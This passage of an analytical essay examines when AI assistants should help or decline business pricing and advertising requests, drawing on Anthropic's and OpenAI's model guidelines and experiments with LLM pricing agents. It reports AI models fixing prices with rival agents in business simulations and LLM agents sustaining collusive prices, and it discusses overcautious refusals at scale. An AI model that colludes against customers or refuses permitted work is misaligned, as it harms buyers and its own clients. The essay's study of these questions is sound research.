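Because many people send Claude similar messages, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message. If the message asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most senders are probably curious or asking for safety reasons, so Claude should answer. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to hurt people.

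This exercise considers what each sender might do with the answer and weighs the good uses against the bad, so on its own it would miss the harm from an advertising race. A thousand shops that want more ad slots may all be honest, and each answer, taken alone, helps the shop that receives it. Adding up those gains would repeat the fallacy of composition. To detect the harm, the model would also have to imagine the shops as neighbours who all act on its answer at once.

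OpenAI gives its models less room to refuse. Its *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's own fixed rules above the instructions of developers and users. A model should refuse to help with illicit behaviour, but it should refuse a request only when the chain of command requires it to. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model begins with the ethics of selling tobacco. By that standard, a model should certainly help a petrol station that wants more profit.

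OpenAI lets a model push back politely, as a conscientious employee would, when a request conflicts with established principles or the user's own interests. But the model may not adopt extra goals, such as enforcing the law or morality. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. It adds that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

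OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two updates to the Spec since then, in December 2025 and August 2026, but the main changes concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own abilities.

### One model working for many clients

One argument for refusal is that AI may replace people who could have objected. Askell and colleagues point out that people trying to seize power illegitimately have needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and that AI could do that work instead. They want Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a plan requires, and to refuse as an employee might refuse to violate antitrust law. A cartel also needs people to contact rivals, keep track of the agreed prices and pass them on to the sales staff, and any of these people may object or go to the authorities. If a model does all of this, there may be nobody else to object.

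A model's refusal can also affect more clients than an employee's. If one consultant turns a shop away, the shop next door may have a more willing one, but a model that refuses the first shop will probably refuse the second as well. In the two-shop table, that would end the advertising race and leave each shop with 5 instead of 3, provided neither found another way to spend heavily.

This argument depends on the model being consistent. If it refuses A but helps B, perhaps because B worded its request differently, A earns 1 and B earns 7. Businesses therefore have good reason to want predictable tools, and OpenAI gives predictability as one of its reasons for writing explicit policies. Timing also matters. Askell and colleagues want Claude to raise concerns before it starts a task, as a surgeon should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop partway through. A shop can cope much more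 easily with a pricing agent that declines the job in November than with one that stops work the week before Christmas.

The strongest reason not to refuse is that a model usually knows little about the market. OpenAI notes that the assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere. A request from one of two petrol stations in a town may be worded exactly like a request from one of fifty bakeries in a city.

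Suppose 1,000 businesses ask a model to help them maximise long-run profit. For each of 950, the help is worth 2 to the business and its customers combined. Each of the other 50 has only one or two rivals, which use the same model, and helping that business costs customers 20 more than the sellers gain.

| The model's policy | Total effect |
|---|---|
| Help all 1,000 | 950 × 2 − 50 × 20 = 900 |
| Decline all 1,000 | 0 |
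| Decline only the harmful 50 | 950 × 2 = 1,900 |

Declining every request would be better than helping everyone only if more than about 91 of the 1,000 requests were harmful. If some of the refused clients found an equivalent tool elsewhere, the three totals would move closer together but stay in the same order. Knowing which requests are harmful raises the total from 900 to 1,900, so better information helps more here than being more willing to refuse.

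The provider is more likely to have that information. Askell and colleagues say that Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal, and can pass on what it learns to Claude through specific guidelines. They expect most of these guidelines to be mundane, such as advice on how to weigh search results. A guideline on pricing could be just as mundane. It could require the model to ask how many local competitors a client has before setting up a pricing agent and, if there are only a few, to use a configuration that performed well for customers in tests. The model would then not have to work out the economics of the petrol trade during a conversation.

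OpenAI's rules would probably also allow a model to ask about the number of competitors. OpenAI says a model should never ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse, but this question is about the market, and the answer would determine a setting rather than whether the model refuses.

A model has no more public mandate than its provider to decide which business practices to allow. If a legislature has examined a practice and permitted it, a model that refuses to help overrules that choice for everyone who depends on the model. This objection is weaker if lawmakers have not yet considered the practice, or if the model only applies a default setting that clients can see and change. Askell and colleagues do not treat the law as the limit of Claude's values, and they note that existing laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, especially once highly capable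 AI systems are acting in the world. Higher petrol prices in a town with two stations are much less serious, so they give a model less reason to act on its own judgement.

### Four requests

The right response depends on how much of the harm is visible in the request and on who would suffer it.

| Request | What the model can tell from the request | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Agree a price floor with rivals | It is illegal and customers would pay | Decline openly and offer help with the shop's own prices |
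| Maximise long-run profit | Very little | Comply, using a set-up tested for its effect on customers |
| Win ad slots at any cost | The client may lose money | Warn the client and propose profit as the objective |
| Maximise teenagers' watch time | The audience is young, and watch time may be a poor guide to its interests | Propose a different objective, and decline features designed to stop viewers leaving |

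Agreeing with competitors on a price floor is itself the offence, so the model can recognise the problem without market data. OpenAI's rule on illicit behaviour and Anthropic's comparison with antitrust law both support refusing, but the model can still offer other help. In an example from OpenAI, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to get an insurance claim approved faster, and the model declines but offers to help with an appeal. Similarly, a shop that wants a price floor may be worried about selling at a loss, and the model can help it work out the lowest price that covers its own costs. The shop is free to adopt that price as a floor as long as it decides alone.

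A model that refused to maximise long-run profit would deny help to the bakery that wants to waste less bread as well as to the petrol station that would raise its prices. A warning would not work either, because a seller who is told that prices tend to rise when its rivals use the same tool would probably take this as a recommendation. Warnings are useful when clients harm one another, but not when they harm their customers.

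The model could propose maximising immediate profit instead, since Keppo and colleagues found that this brought prices down to about the competitive level. But this would often be bad advice, because a shop that cares only about this month's profit might neglect repairs or cheat regular customers. A better choice is a set-up that keeps the long-run objective but makes the model more willing to try lower prices.

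A client who asks for ad slots at any cost probably does not mean it literally. Askell and colleagues want Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the goal behind them. A shop presumably wants ad slots because they bring in profitable customers. Winning more slots can lower the shop's profit, as in the example with slots X and Y, so a warning would serve the client. If the shop still wants to win every slot, perhaps because it opens next week, the model should ask for a spending limit and comply. Making profit the objective would prevent the waste in the slot example, but it would not end the race between the two shops, because heavy spending is profitable for each.

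**Teenagers' watch time.** This case is the hardest of the four because a company that makes maths lessons could send the same request as a platform with an endless feed. Askell and colleagues write that media optimised for engagement can fail to serve users' long-term interests, and they want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. OpenAI says it intends to optimise its models' responses for users' benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site". Anthropic and OpenAI therefore reject, for their own assistants, much the same objective that a video platform might give to their models.

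The evidence does not justify refusing all work on recommenders for teenagers, because the experiment on what TikTok is worth to its users involved college students and did not isolate the effect of the ranking. But the evidence is strong enough for the model to propose another measure, such as whether viewers say the next day that they were glad they watched. The model should decline if the client asks for notifications timed to bring back teenagers who are trying to quit, because the purpose of that feature is to undo their decision.

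### What if every copy did this?

A model could test any of these requests by considering what would happen if every copy of it gave the same answer. The question "what if everyone did that?" is usually hypothetical for a person, but for a model the answer can be close to a forecast, because copies often respond similarly to similar requests.

Asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way can encourage restraint among people who share a resource. Suppose five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish they leave each month double by the next, up to that limit. Starting from a full lake, they can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, or 10 each. If one fisher takes 20, he gains an extra 10 tonnes that month and does only modest damage to the stock. If all five take 20, they empty the lake. In the 2024 GovSim experiments, language models that shared resources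 of this kind were less likely to use them up when prompted to consider this question.

Among sellers, the same question can lead to monopoly pricing. In the four-seller market, if a model counts only the effects on its clients, every copy will charge the monopoly price of 2.05. Including customers in the calculation shows that they lose more than the sellers gain.

Including customers' gains in the total rules out the monopoly price but does not identify one correct price. The total for sellers and customers is about 1.35 whether the sellers charge the competitive price of 1.33 or the cost of 1.00. Charging only the cost gives all of the gain to customers, and sellers with any fixed costs could not stay in business for long.

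High prices could be easier to sustain when a model assumes its rivals are copies of itself than in ordinary tacit collusion, which depends on the fear of later punishment. If the model cuts its price, it expects the copies to cut theirs in the same round, so it sees no advantage in undercutting them even if the sellers will never meet again. Harrington worried about algorithms that a developer designs to recognise one another, but a general-purpose model might reach the same result by reasoning alone.

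A developer that teaches a model to think about its copies, so that it will be more careful with shared resources, should also test the model in a market with customers. Thinking about copies is most useful when the provider or model is deciding what kind of help to give, and that decision must take into account everyone affected. A pricing agent should not use this reasoning to choose a price. Askell and colleagues describe a similar division for negotiations in which Claude may face another copy of itself that represents someone else. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but should not represent its interests. By analogy, a copy that sets prices for a rival shop is a competitor, even though it is the same model.

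Refusals can also do harm when many copies of a model make them. OpenAI warns that if a model avoids certain topics at scale, some viewpoints may disappear from public life. Similarly, if every copy declined to help new shops outbid established ones for ads, the established shops would find it easier to keep their customers.

### Price-fixing in simulated businesses

Written guidance helps only if models follow it. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, found price-fixing in 9 of 12 business simulations with Claude Fable 5 and in 4 of 12 with Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to fix prices. The results are therefore weak evidence that Fable 5 fixes prices more often, but they show that both models sometimes do it.

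Andon Labs also found broken price agreements in a July 2026 test. A seller that breaks one usually does so by charging less, so customers may benefit from the dishonesty. Training a model to keep its promises could therefore make a cartel more stable, unless the developer also trains it not to make price agreements.

The request for a price floor was the easiest of the four to judge, because the model could recognise the offence from the wording. But when a model runs a business, an agreement with a rival can come up as one step among hundreds towards a higher bank balance, and the client may never have asked for it. Askell and colleagues generally hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what people instruct it to do. By that standard, a model that proposes a cartel when its client asked only for profit has behaved worse than one that joined a cartel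 on instructions.

The model might suspect that the business is not real, but neither developer accepts this as an excuse. OpenAI wants its models to act as if their actions have real effects, even when they are probably in a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A provider that wants to know whether its model will fix prices should therefore test it in a long business simulation with rivals it can contact, as well as asking it directly to join a cartel.

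### How much can instructions change?

Models can also keep prices high without any agreement, and there is some evidence on how far instructions can prevent this. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 setting prices for each of two sellers. Garra used two of their prompts, both asking for the highest long-run profit. The first told the model to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. The second encouraged it to explore and pointed out that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. Garra ran each prompt 21 times, for 300 rounds per run.

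| Prompt | Runs with prices above the competitive level | Runs with prices above the monopoly level |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid undermining profitability | 76% | about 5% |
| Explore, and consider undercutting | 29% | none |

The same objective can therefore do less harm when a different sentence follows it. A model that helps a shop write instructions for its pricing agent could suggest the second prompt, but the shop might not want it, because the sellers' combined profit was also significantly lower under that prompt.

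Garra describes how Fish and colleagues investigated why the wording matters. They returned to an earlier point in a completed run and replaced the model's notes with a concern about starting a price war. When the model chose a price again, it chose a significantly higher one. The first prompt also led the model to write more notes about avoiding price wars, so an instruction that sounds merely prudent may raise prices by making the model more cautious about cutting them.

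Garra then tried three ways of bringing prices down. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but did not remove the problem, a slightly better result than in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, where a written ban made no reliable difference. Subtracting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits brought prices under the first prompt close to the competitive level and removed the significant difference between the two prompts. Adding another active seller had the largest effect, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for that larger market.

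The damages were based on Harrington's 2005 model of cartels. In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine does not, because it does not depend on the size of the overcharge. A provider could apply this idea by designing its pricing agent's objective to count part of any overcharge as a cost. The provider would first need to estimate the competitive price, and clients could still switch to an agent without the penalty.

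These results come from one fairly cheap model in a market with two sellers. Prices were also lower to begin with than in the original GPT-4 experiment, so the interventions had less to correct. But Garra's experiments cost only about $100 in total, so a provider could easily afford to repeat them with each new model before choosing the default instructions for its pricing tools.
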